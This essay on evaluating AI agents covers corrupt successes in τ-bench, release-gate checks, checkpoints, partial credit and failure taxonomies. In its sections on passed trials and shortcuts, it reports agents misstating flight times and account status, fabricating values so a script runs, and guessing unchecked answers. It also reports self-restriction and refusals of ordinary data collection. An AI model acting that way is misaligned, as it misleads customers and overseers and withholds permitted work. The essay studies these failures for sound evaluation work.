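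After any repair to the grader, the team should use it to regrade the stored outcomes from the agent's old version. Otherwise, when the shop's score rises from 69% to 76% because the grader stopped rejecting good work, the seven-point gain will look like an improvement in the agent.

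## What the records of passed trials contain

Even a grader that judges every outcome correctly doesn't check how the agent reached it. If the shop's agent refunds the water bottle without checking that the caller is Mei Davis, the database still ends up in the correct state and the trial passes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this kind of pass a corrupt success. The transcript would show that the agent skipped the identity check, but people who build tests disagree about whether to grade transcripts at all.

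### Should a test grade the path?

Anthropic found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls was too brittle, and advises that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. Yet its sample tests do grade some steps, such as the identity check in a refund example and running the project's tests in a programming example.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test has to predict how an agent will behave in use, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change to the scaffold or the environment. They are answering a stronger objection, which they call "a win is a win". It holds that an agent that succeeds through an unforeseen shortcut has shown a real capability, and that separate tests can look for costly or dangerous actions.

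In the customer service refund test, the caller is always the real Mei Davis, so skipping the identity check does no harm. The rule is there to protect customers from strangers who might try to use their accounts. A team should add tasks with impostors, but it can also get evidence about identification from every refund trial by checking the transcript.

Anthropic objects to rigid sequences, but most rules don't need one. Suppose the refund takes six different tool calls. A fixed sequence allows only one of the 720 possible orders, while a rule that identification comes first and the return comes last allows 24, so the agent can look up the chair and the pet bed in either order.

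Deciding what the rules are is harder. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on blocking unsafe tool calls, describes a τ²-bench trial in which GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then canceled it. The paper treats the upgrade as a workaround that violates the airline's policy. But the trial earned full credit for matching the expected database, which suggests that the reference solution also includes the upgrade. Anthropic was more forgiving of the airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found.

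In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, an agent searches a product catalog before fetching a product, although the rules allow only a direct fetch. The agent returns a correct description, but the correct description doesn't show whether the extra search is acceptable. The tool leaves such decisions to the workflow's owner, who has to write them into the test.

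### Order, prohibitions and truthfulness

Code can check most rules about the order of steps by reading the list of tool calls. Tests of these rules should include difficult customers. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, some callers demand a replacement card without the required freeze. The agents handled only one of 33 such calls correctly, and they often spoke fluently while failing to follow the required order.

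Rules about consent are harder to check because they depend on language. Code can find the customer's last message before a refund, but deciding whether it meant yes requires interpretation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker that required an exact word when the policy required only clear agreement. The number of violations found also depends on how strict the rules are. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another system for blocking calls, stopped 411 calls in τ²-bench because an earlier step was missing, and 164 of them violated only its two stricter rules.

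Code is also well suited to checking prohibitions. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received full transcripts and the grader's source code but missed 12 of 27 safety violations that coded checks on the tool calls had caught. When it also received the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. With so few violations, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 28% to 63%, but even 28% is too high for enforcing a rule against unauthorized refunds.

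A check on prohibited actions should record attempts and effects separately, as *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) does for agents in business software. *PolicyGuard* reports a trial in which the agent tried to cover a $192 fare difference with a gift card, on the false assumption that the card held $200. The airline's system refused because the balance was too low, and only this refusal prevented any harm. The database didn't change, and the task received full credit in all four trials.

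Checking whether an agent reported truthfully requires comparing what it told the customer with what its tools returned. The final state of the database can't show that the agent quoted the wrong departure time or revealed somebody else's address. An agent can phrase the same fact in many ways, so this comparison usually needs an LLM judge or a person. The most obvious untrue report is a claim to have completed a task that the agent failed, but agents also misinform customers in trials they pass.

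### Corrupt successes in τ-bench

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task. They compared what each agent saw, said and did through four consistency checks:

- **Data faithfulness:** Do the agent's statements match the data its tools returned?
- **Policy faithfulness:** Do its statements about the policy match the policy?
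- **Policy compliance:** Do its actions follow the policy?
- **Execution consistency:** Do its claims about its actions match the tool calls it made?

Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes ($I_{\text{intent}}$) and dealt with every direct question ($I_{\text{qf}}$). GPT-5 judged all six, with access to the policy, the task's reference information and the whole transcript. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the paper multiplies them by the ordinary grade $U$:

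$$U' = U \times I_{\text{pc}} \times I_{\text{pf}} \times I_{\text{ec}} \times I_{\text{df}} \times I_{\text{intent}} \times I_{\text{qf}}$$

A single violation therefore turns a pass into a failure.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Success rate after the checks | Share of passes found corrupt | pass^4 | pass^4 after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
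| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The checks can change which agent a team would choose. Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on the retail tasks before the checks but trailed it by 11 points after them.

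For GPT-5 on the retail tasks, pass^4 fell from 58% to 24%, while pass@4 fell only from 92% to 87%. The agent completed most tasks properly at least once, so it was usually able to follow the rules but didn't follow them every time.

In one trial that Kimi passed, a customer wanted to move a trip to the next day. The agent booked the right flights but told the customer that the second one left at 5 PM, six hours before the 23:00 departure the tool had returned. When the airline's system rejected the customer's chosen form of payment, the agent also switched to a gift card without asking. The grader passed the trial because the database matched the reference.

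In one of GPT-5's passed trials, a caller with regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the account and saw that the membership was regular, but still described the caller as a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. The test checked only that the agent had looked up the account and had not changed the database. Anyone who trusted the note might have granted compensation that the caller wasn't entitled to.

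#### How reliable are these figures?

Cao and colleagues read the records of all 131 passed airline trials that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them as corrupt, including 30 of 32 for GPT-5. In the other two GPT-5 trials, the judge had attributed to the agent something the simulated environment did.

However, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents. The hand check shows that it rarely flagged a pass wrongly, but the paper reports no similar check of the 88 GPT-5 airline passes that the judge cleared. If GPT-5 judged its own transcripts leniently, its 27% is too low and its lead over the other two agents is too large. Reading a sample of the cleared passes, or having another company's model judge them, would test this.

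Some corrupt successes also reflect faults in the test. In one airline trial, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book. The trial passed because the database hadn't changed, but it would have failed if the agent had made the perfectly legitimate booking. (The agent did make one mistake of its own, which was to start a transfer to a human after the customer had refused one.)

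The violation rate also depends on what counts as a violation. *LEANGUARD* counted only tool calls that broke the policy, not what the agent said, and its judge flagged 9.7% of τ²-bench trials. That is close to the 9% of GPT-5's retail trials that failed Cao and colleagues' policy-compliance check, although the agents and tasks may not be comparable. Violations in what agents said probably account for much of the difference between *LEANGUARD*'s figure and the larger totals.

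Checking passed trials against rules that people wrote in advance can also reveal many violations. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), two authors independently worked out the required steps from τ²-bench's telecom policy and support manual, then reconciled their versions. An agent with a system guiding it through the workflow passed 142 of 160 telecom trials, but it broke the required process in 52 of those passes (37%).

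Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't account for how serious a violation is, so two corrupt successes both count as zero even though only one lost the customer money. In that trial, Mistral charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. In the other, Kimi said that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that a cabin upgrade is allowed.

### When most violations are minor

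Severity matters even more when interpreting the results in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). They built AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses an LLM judge to check transcripts against them. They applied it to 424 τ²-bench transcripts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude transcripts that had earned full credit.

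In 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's transcripts, the agent sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same turn, which its instructions prohibited. This rarely affects the customer. Eleven others involved doing arithmetic without the required calculator, which is riskier but harmless if the answer is right. The paper doesn't report how many passes would still contain a violation if a team dropped the rule about simultaneous messages.

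A total is a poor release gate because it would favor o4-mini, the model with the most serious security fault of the three. The models had similar success rates, from 37.5% to 41.4%. GPT-4.1 sent a message alongside a tool call 29 times, while o4-mini never did, and o4-mini had by far the best score for following rules about the order of steps. But o4-mini was also the only model that changed accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times.

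AgentPex tries to prevent good scores on minor matters from hiding a serious failure. Each evaluator $i$ gives a score $S_i$ from 0 to 100 and has a weight $w_i$. The total is a weighted average that can't exceed the lowest score in a critical group $C$:

$$S = \min\left(\min_{c \in C} S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

The result depends on which rules are in the critical group. That group includes rules about the agent's messages, while rules about the order of steps are only "important". In the paper's main example, the agent correctly canceled two duplicate reservations but scored 85 because the judge objected to remarks such as its comment that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". A skipped identity check would lower the average but might not trigger the cap.

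AgentPex also marked this agent down for not rereading the reservations after canceling them. The agent's instructions didn't include that step, which came from a plan that AgentPex's own model had predicted. Sharma and colleagues defend the step because tool calls can fail silently. A team that agrees should add it to the agent's instructions before grading the agent on it. AgentPex can also deduct points twice for a single mistake when it lists one instruction under two headings.

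The flags seem reasonably accurate. Annotators examined 13 flagged telecom transcripts and found no false alarms, though a sample that small is still compatible with a false-alarm share as high as about 21%. AgentPex costs about two cents per transcript, so checking five trials of each of the 115 retail tasks would cost around $11. People's attention is scarcer than money, and Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop responding if stylistic slips are reported alongside security failures. They recommend separating mandatory rules from advisory ones, which teams have to do before they can use the results to block a release.

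### Guesses, leaks and persuasion

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 trials across nine models and nine sets of tasks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They used GPT-5 to search 1,634 transcripts from three of these sets for particular behaviors. GPT-5 found that agents had violated instructions in 45% of passed trials on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and in 28% of those on CORE-Bench.

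The two percentages count different kinds of violation. On AssistantBench, a violation meant giving an answer without doing the research to support it, such as naming the closest bar and claiming without checking that it had wheelchair access. On CORE-Bench, it meant using the wrong labels or data types in the results file. An agent that skipped the research may have guessed correctly and could fail on a similar question, whereas the CORE-Bench violations are mostly formatting errors. People confirmed 87% of a sample of 49 AssistantBench flags, so the true figure for that benchmark may be closer to 39%, not counting any violations the judge missed.

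The transcripts also revealed shortcuts. One CORE-Bench agent couldn't get a script to run, so it edited the file to include made-up values. In eight AssistantBench trials, agents found the answer on a web page, but at least two carried on without using it. A rule that failed every agent that opened such a page would fail those two despite their good behavior.

Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on τ-bench trials when they found on inspection that the scaffold's example conversations included tasks from the test itself. They discarded all the results. A success rate could not have revealed the leak, because a high rate can come from leaked tasks as well as from a capable agent.

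The paper's most striking examples of harm came from this discarded scaffold. In one, the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. These cases show how much more harm one failure can do than another, but not how often passed trials contain serious harm.

Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the tasks. When they excluded these, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of that difference comes from the method, because they began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. Still, Cuadron and colleagues had independently flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks.

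In nine of the faulty tasks, the reference answer contradicted the airline's policy. An agent can pass such a task only by breaking a rule, so path checks would label the pass corrupt. A team should repair these tasks before counting corrupt successes.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, the usual measure, but customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a business that expects its customers to ask for exceptions would still have good reason to prefer Gemini.

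When language models read the transcripts, their grading may need checking too, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over many steps. Their results partly support this. Two LLM judges found 92% and 96% of the faulty tasks, but they flagged 35 and 33 tasks in total, so a person still had to remove the false alarms.

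### Hard conditions and diagnostics

A path check should be a hard condition in a release gate only if the organization has written the rule down and breaking it can cause real harm even when the outcome is correct. The evidence of a violation also has to be clear enough that a single case justifies holding the release. For the shop's refund agent, that suggests the following division:

| Check | How to decide | Role in the gate |
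|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before opening or changing an account | Code | Hard condition |
| Get the customer's consent before a refund or exchange | Code finds the reply, a judge reads it, a person confirms any violation | Hard condition |
| Never complete a forbidden action or exceed a refund limit | Code | Hard condition |
| State prices, dates and account status correctly | A judge flags errors, a person confirms them | Hard condition if the error could cost someone money or a missed flight |
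| Attempt a forbidden action that the system refuses | Code | Diagnostic, if the live system would refuse it too |
| Omit a harmless detail of the policy | Judge | Diagnostic |
| Make extra lookups, use the wrong tone or depart from a predicted plan | Code or judge | Diagnostic |

Severe violations need a separate count, for the same reason that Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average. One confirmed case should hold the release until someone explains it.

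People need to confirm a judge's flags because false alarms make up a larger share of them as agents improve. In the airline trials of Cao and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged two of GPT-5's roughly 90 clean passes, or about 2%. Those errors hardly mattered when a quarter of the passes were corrupt. But if only 2% of an agent's passes were corrupt, about half of the flags would be wrong at the same error rate.

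Diagnostics help developers investigate but can mislead them about causes. On AssistantBench, agents passed 77% of the trials in which they checked their answer against a second source, compared with 55% of the others. Requiring a second source might help, or agents may have more time to check their answers on easy tasks. To find out, a team would have to run the same tasks with and without the requirement.

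Before making a rule a hard condition, the team should replay it on old transcripts that passed. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, did this with τ²-bench. Its rule on confirming bookings would have refused five of the six booking calls in passed airline trials. Most refusals in its replays happened because the agent made a second change after a single confirmation. The policy's owner has to decide whether one confirmation can cover two changes. If it can, the rule would block good releases; if not, the five calls were real violations.

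The same rule does less harm when it runs in the live system. An agent whose booking call is refused can ask the customer again, so the mistake leads to one extra question instead of a failed trial. *Soteria* does this for cancellations by blocking the call until the agent has checked that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. If the shop enforces its identity rule this way, it should run its release tests with the block on and count how often it stops the agent.

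## Where failed trials stop and what kinds of failure they are

One agent may fail the water-bottle task because it never finds Mei Davis's account. Another may find the account, quote both sums, get her consent and then end the conversation without calling the return tool. Both score zero, although the first needs to get better at searching and the second at finishing. Researchers tell such failures apart by recording how far each trial got, or by reading the transcripts and sorting the failures into kinds.

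### Two agents at 40%

Suppose a task has one decisive stage, where the agent has everything it needs for the hard part. In the refund task, the agent might reach this stage when it has opened the right order and can weigh the return against the exchange. The success rate is then a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{reach})$$

Agent A reaches the decisive stage in half its trials and then succeeds in 80% of them. Agent B always reaches it and succeeds in 40%. Out of 100 trials each:

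| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops before the decisive stage | 50 | 0 |
| Reaches it and fails | 10 | 60 |
| Passes | 40 | 40 |
| Passes if a repair gets every trial to the stage | 80 | 40 |
| Passes if a repair prevents every later failure | 50 | 100 |

A better search tool could double agent A's success rate but wouldn't help agent B. Running more trials won't show this difference unless someone records whether each trial reached the stage. If all tasks are equally hard, consistency measures won't show it either, because both agents have the same pass^k. With the stage recorded, five trials of each agent are usually enough to tell them apart, since agent A would reach the stage in all five only 3% of the time.

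The 80 in the table may be too high if tasks differ in difficulty. The trials in which agent A never reaches the decisive stage may involve harder customers, and the agent might do worse with them even after the repair.

### Checkpoints in long security tasks

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, found a real case of this in security tasks that agents carried out in a sealed test environment. The main task was meant to test whether agents could retain information and reuse it. The agent had to find a piece of information, complete 2, 8 or 20 other steps, depending on the version, and then use the information to get the final result.

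The researchers set ten checkpoints and credited each one only when the transcript showed that the agent had reached it, not just attempted it. The gating checkpoint is the earliest point at which the agent can use the ability under test. In this test, the gating checkpoint was seeing the information.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 5 of 15 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never saw the information it needed to reuse. It passed five of the six trials in which it did see it, so its low success rate doesn't show that it reuses information poorly.

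The researchers first tried to fix a memory problem by reminding the agent of information it had already seen. Only two of five matched pairs of trials got far enough to test this, and in both the agent succeeded with or without the reminder. The transcripts suggested that Flash was failing earlier, because it kept trying to connect to one service in the wrong way instead of exploring the others. The researchers therefore wrote a hint that explained how to connect to the services without revealing the information or where to find it. They compared it with a neutral message of the same length in 92 matched copies of the task, then repeated the experiment unchanged with Gemini 3.7 Flash. A few trials crashed, leaving 87 usable pairs in the first experiment and 91 in the second.

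| Model and message | Saw the information | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, neutral message | 57 of 87 (66%) | 56 (64%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hint | 83 of 87 (95%) | 82 (94%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, neutral message | 90 of 91 (99%) | 40 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, hint | 72 of 91 (79%) | 28 (31%) |

The hint clearly helped the older model find the information. That model passed 98% of the trials in which it saw the information, across all conditions, including one with no message. This supports the diagnosis much better than five passes out of six, which are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

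The newer model, by contrast, nearly always found the information and then usually failed. The hint made it less likely to see the information (p = 0.00004). Its success rate also dropped with the hint, though that could be chance (p = 0.08). A team that added the hint to its prompt for the old model and kept it after upgrading would have made the new model worse at finding the information.

Checkpoints show where a trial stopped, but finding out why takes further investigation. Shao and colleagues don't determine why the newer model failed later on. One possible cause is the scaffold, which they kept unchanged from the older model. It cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, which may be too few for a newer model.

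Checkpoints can also show that a task doesn't test what its designers intended. Another task was meant to compare how agents respond when they return to a plan that has given an unclear result, but no agent returned to the plan in any of the 20 trials. In a third task, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed four of five short trials but only two of five long ones. It found the information in all five long trials, and the three that failed stopped at an extra search that only the long version required, so the lower pass rate isn't evidence of forgetting.

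### Looking, recognizing and acting

In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced stages in a setting closer to customer service. They had six current systems act as a personal assistant for 60 simulated days. Each of the eight simulated worlds had 24 problems that the assistant had to discover for itself, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid when the bank records showed a payment. With three runs per world, each system had 576 chances to solve a problem.

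| System | Opened a relevant source | Recognized the risk | Had the evidence in time | Took an accepted action | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 80.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.5% | 86.3% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.9% | 60.2% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4% | 63.0% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 56.2% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
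| Grok 4.6 | 86.8% | 58.9% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

The paper contrasts Gemini, which often looked at the right source without recognizing the risk, with Grok, which often recognized a risk and didn't act. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, because Grok lost 28 points between looking and recognizing, almost as many as Gemini's 31. Grok's distinctive weakness is that it acted on only 56% of the problems it identified in time, compared with 78% for Gemini. If Grok had acted as often as Gemini, and its actions had worked at their usual rate, it would have solved about 33% of the problems and overtaken Gemini.

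Missing information explains only part of the failures, because in 49.5% of them the system had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. In one, Qwen asked for a rent review, and the reply said that its evidence didn't match the required procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, although nobody had asked for it. It saved a note to retry when the record arrived and was still waiting five days later. The researchers call this self-restriction, and it accounts for 18.9% of the failures they classified.

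Fable and Qwen solved 208 and 206 problems, but they failed for different reasons. Information gaps caused 46% of Fable's classified failures and 25% of Qwen's, while self-restriction caused 23% and 30%. In 150 of 576 cases (26%), one model succeeded where the other failed. Run-to-run variation could account for this difference, since some of the agents tested by Rabanser and colleagues varied as much between two runs of the same version.

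Zhang and colleagues tried a few repairs matched to the failures. At two points where Gemini had stalled, supplying missing facts raised its success from none of three runs to all three. At a third point, most results were too unclear to score. Reminding a system to follow up worked less well. In one case, Gemini resumed work after the reminder but finished on day 27, five days after the deadline. In a separate test, the researchers planted a false note telling an older Qwen model not to contact someone. The model made the permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the note and in all 60 after they corrected it. The first two experiments are tiny, but they suggest that the kind of failure matters when choosing a repair.

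The ranking of the six systems deserves some caution because GPT-6 Astra ran in a different scaffold from the other five, which may explain part of its lead. Two LLM reviewers judged the stages without being told which system produced each transcript, and people also examined all 144.

### Partial credit

A team can turn checkpoints into a score by giving each trial credit for the stages it completed. This is most useful for hard capability tasks, where partial credit can show that one version of an agent gets further than another even if both fail every task. Partial credit can also distinguish agents in fewer trials, as *UserSWE* found with its finer-grained score.

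If the checkpoint score replaces the success rate, an agent that never finishes a task can rank above one that finishes most of them. Suppose the refund task has six equally weighted checkpoints: identify the customer, open the order, look up the exchange prices, quote both sums, get consent, and make the return. An agent that always completes the first five but never makes the return scores 83%, and no customer gets a refund. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks and gives up immediately on the rest scores 60%.

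The results in *OptionWorld* show a similar pattern. The researchers scored six stages, and an equal-weight average puts GPT-6 Astra at 75.4% and DeepSeek at 74.5%, practically a tie. Yet GPT-6 Astra's solve rate was 13 percentage points higher. DeepSeek makes up the difference mostly by opening more sources, which doesn't help a user who needed a problem with the premium solved.

The number of tool calls is an even worse measure of progress. Qwen made 12,553 calls, compared with Fable's 8,049, but solved two fewer problems. About 44% of Qwen's extra calls only reported a risk or set a reminder to check on that risk.

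One remedy is to make some checkpoints critical, like FrontierCode's blocking criteria, so that failing one makes the whole score zero. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a set of tasks on editing presentations, rejects a similar rule from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, because it often gives no credit for real progress, as when an agent adds the required circle to a diagram but puts it in the wrong place. PPT-Eval instead gives proportional credit for the critical parts. I think proportional credit is right for a developer, who wants to know that the circle is there, but a release gate for refunds should give zero to an agent that does everything except the refund.

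Checkpoints that assume one route are harder to repair. Like fixed sequences of tool calls, they penalize valid alternatives, such as finding Mei Davis by name and postcode instead of by email. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing security tasks that have a single solution path, which few customer service tasks have. It gives credit for reaching milestones rather than for using a particular tool.

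Proof graders have the same difficulty because a theorem may have several valid proofs. The marking scheme in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) can list parallel chains of checkpoints, and the grader uses the chain or permitted combination that earns the most points. A refund test could likewise have one chain for lookup by email and another for lookup by name and postcode. It would still miss valid routes that nobody had thought of, so passed trials with low partial scores are worth checking for possible faults in the checkpoints.

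A checkpoint grader also needs a way to answer "Unknown". *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lets its grader abstain when the saved transcript doesn't show whether the agent completed a step.

Partial scores from different tasks also don't mean the same thing. Half credit might mean issuing one of two refunds in one task, and a polite greeting plus an identity check in another. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of structured reasoning, therefore never averages partial scores across task types. It reports full success overall and uses partial scores only for diagnosis within each type, which seems the right policy for release tests too.

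### Sorting failures into kinds

Checkpoints need a task with known stages, whereas people can apply a taxonomy of failures to transcripts from many tasks. Cemri and colleagues published one such taxonomy, MAST, in 2025 for systems in which several agents work together, and several later papers compare their own categories with it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports that Cemri and colleagues found 14 kinds of failure in three groups. About 42% of failures came from the specification and design of the system, 37% from agents misunderstanding one another, and the rest from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

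Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, ran three agent frameworks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. The agents failed 104 of 204 trials, and the researchers traced these failures to 19 causes, grouped by whether they arose in planning, execution or the final response. The smaller model did better, passing 54 trials to GPT-4o's 46. GPT-4o sometimes made a valid plan and then stopped to ask for confirmation or refused to collect data from a website.

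Some of these categories describe how a trial ended rather than what went wrong. One agent couldn't find a column because the column's name contained an extra space. It tried another method, failed again and continued until it ran out of turns. The paper classifies this as "maximum rounds exceeded", a failure of the final response, but it could equally be a failure to learn from errors, which the paper lists under planning. A team that counted these labels might raise the turn limit, even though the agent needed to check the column names.

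Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 transcripts from three models, including those of passed trials, and derived the failure categories from them. Four patterns recurred: acting without checking the facts, replacing something missing with a plausible substitute, getting distracted by irrelevant data, and breaking down under load. In one example of the first pattern, Granite 4 Small kept guessing the names of database tables and passed 13 of 30 trials of a task. It passed all 30 after an instruction was added to inspect the database's structure first.

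Two larger studies followed. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) built its taxonomy from research papers and from problems developers reported on GitHub. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined failures of three leading models on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks.

To compare how consistently people apply such categories, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

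$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of failures and would be expected to agree on a third by chance, kappa is 0.70.

| Taxonomy | Material | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Seven multi-agent frameworks, over 200 tasks | 14 | κ = 0.88 |
| Lu, Li and Huo | 104 failed trials | 19 | Three coders reached consensus by discussion |
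| Roig | 900 transcripts | 4 broad patterns | A single author |
| Li and colleagues | 1,593 records of failures | 65 | κ = 0.65 for GitHub, 0.72 for papers |
| Shi and colleagues | 200 transcripts read by people, 6,028 by an LLM judge | 12 | κ = 0.66 between people, 0.51 for the judge |

Kappa depends on the categories and on how much the coders have practiced together, so these figures aren't a ranking of the taxonomies. In a pilot, Li and colleagues' coders reached only 0.3 to 0.4, and their agreement improved after they rewrote the definitions. An average also hides categories with low agreement. In the study by Shi and colleagues, six of the 12 kinds of failure had a kappa below 0.5.

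Annotators tend to agree more about a failure when it leaves concrete evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that annotators could settle cases such as code that contradicted the agent's report more easily than failures of judgment. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), experts' agreement on whether agents had established the facts they needed was only 0.40. Two language models that labeled failures for *BenchTrace* (2026) also had trouble agreeing, with kappa ranging from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks.

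A team should be careful when comparing failure profiles between releases. If 18 of 60 failures are search failures, the share is 30%, but the confidence interval is 20% to 43% even if every label is correct. Changing the labeler or judge between releases could shift the share further.

#### Do the categories agree, and do they still fit?

The taxonomies overlap less than their similar vocabulary suggests. Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 and found that 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from papers belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Every MAST type matched at least one of theirs. When they checked 50 failures individually, they judged that 78% could not be expressed in MAST, compared with 66% of the same failures under the type-by-type match. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is large by either method.

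Most of the mismatch between MAST and the GitHub reports comes from differences in scope. MAST describes how agents work together, while the GitHub reports include many outages and changed interfaces. Even for multi-agent systems, how well MAST fits depends on the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep their information private and found that three MAST categories, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't arise in such systems.

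Several classification schemes include repeating a failed step, losing earlier information and finishing without a proper check, though under different names. All three also appear in a taxonomy for single agents working at a command line, which groups nine kinds of failure under execution, coherence and verification. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) still used this taxonomy in November 2026, but a language model assigned all the labels.

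Broad categories still fit new failures. Li and colleagues froze their taxonomy, then tried it on 69 failures from studies published between July 2025 and September 2026, and 68 fitted. But the taxonomy has 65 types, including some general ones for unclear cases, so it will fit almost anything. The share of failures of each type in older studies is much less likely to hold. GPT-4o and Granite often wrote faulty code or malformed tool calls. In *OptionWorld*, such execution errors made up only 2.0% of classified failures, far behind information gaps, unused chances to act and self-restriction. The tasks also differed, so better models may not fully explain the difference.

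Shi and colleagues found that wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and code changes that broke hidden tests dominated the failures of leading models. They also rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. Anyone using a taxonomy with no category for faulty tests will attribute failures on such tasks to the agent.

Failure profiles can still show a team something that the success rate can't. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 13 of 90 runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 10 of 98. A quarter of Qwen's failures ended before it produced any number, compared with 7% of MiniMax's. MiniMax more often rewrote the experiment without checking the result, which accounted for 31% of its failures and 21% of Qwen's.

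The same visible failure can also have different causes. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool call, which may fail because the agent invented an argument, the service was down, or the service returned a garbled reply that the agent didn't check. Among 771 GitHub failures that occurred while an agent was carrying out an action, they attributed 61% to something outside the agent. They looked at 50 of the 771 and could see a fix in 17. Ten of those 17 failures had outside causes, and developers fixed all ten without changing the agent. Developers did change the agent in four of the other seven.

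## How accurately a failure can be traced to its cause

Knowing where a trial stopped, or what kind of failure occurred, narrows the search for a fault. To repair the agent, a developer also has to find the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution.

### The causal step

The causal step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *HPFA* (2026), a method for locating faults in a model's reasoning, tests a suspected step by keeping every step before it, replacing it with a corrected version, and having the system generate the rest again. If correcting any one of several steps would produce a success, the earliest is the cause and the others are its consequences.

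Suppose the shop's agent fails the water-bottle task like this:

1. The agent finds Mei Davis's account by email.
2. It opens her order and reads the price of the bottle, $54.04.
3. It looks up the cheapest chair and pet bed, misreads one price by $20, and works out that the exchange would save $61.64 instead of $41.64.
4. It tells her that the exchange saves more than the return.
5. She says yes, and it makes the exchange.
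6. She asks about the bottle, and it replies that the shop allows no further changes to this order.

The mistake that causes the failure happens at step 3, makes the database wrong at step 5, and becomes visible at step 6. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the trial cannot succeed after step 5. But checking the sum before quoting it at step 4, or before making the exchange at step 5, would also have led to the refund. One reader might therefore blame step 3, where the mistake began, and another step 5, the last chance to stop it.

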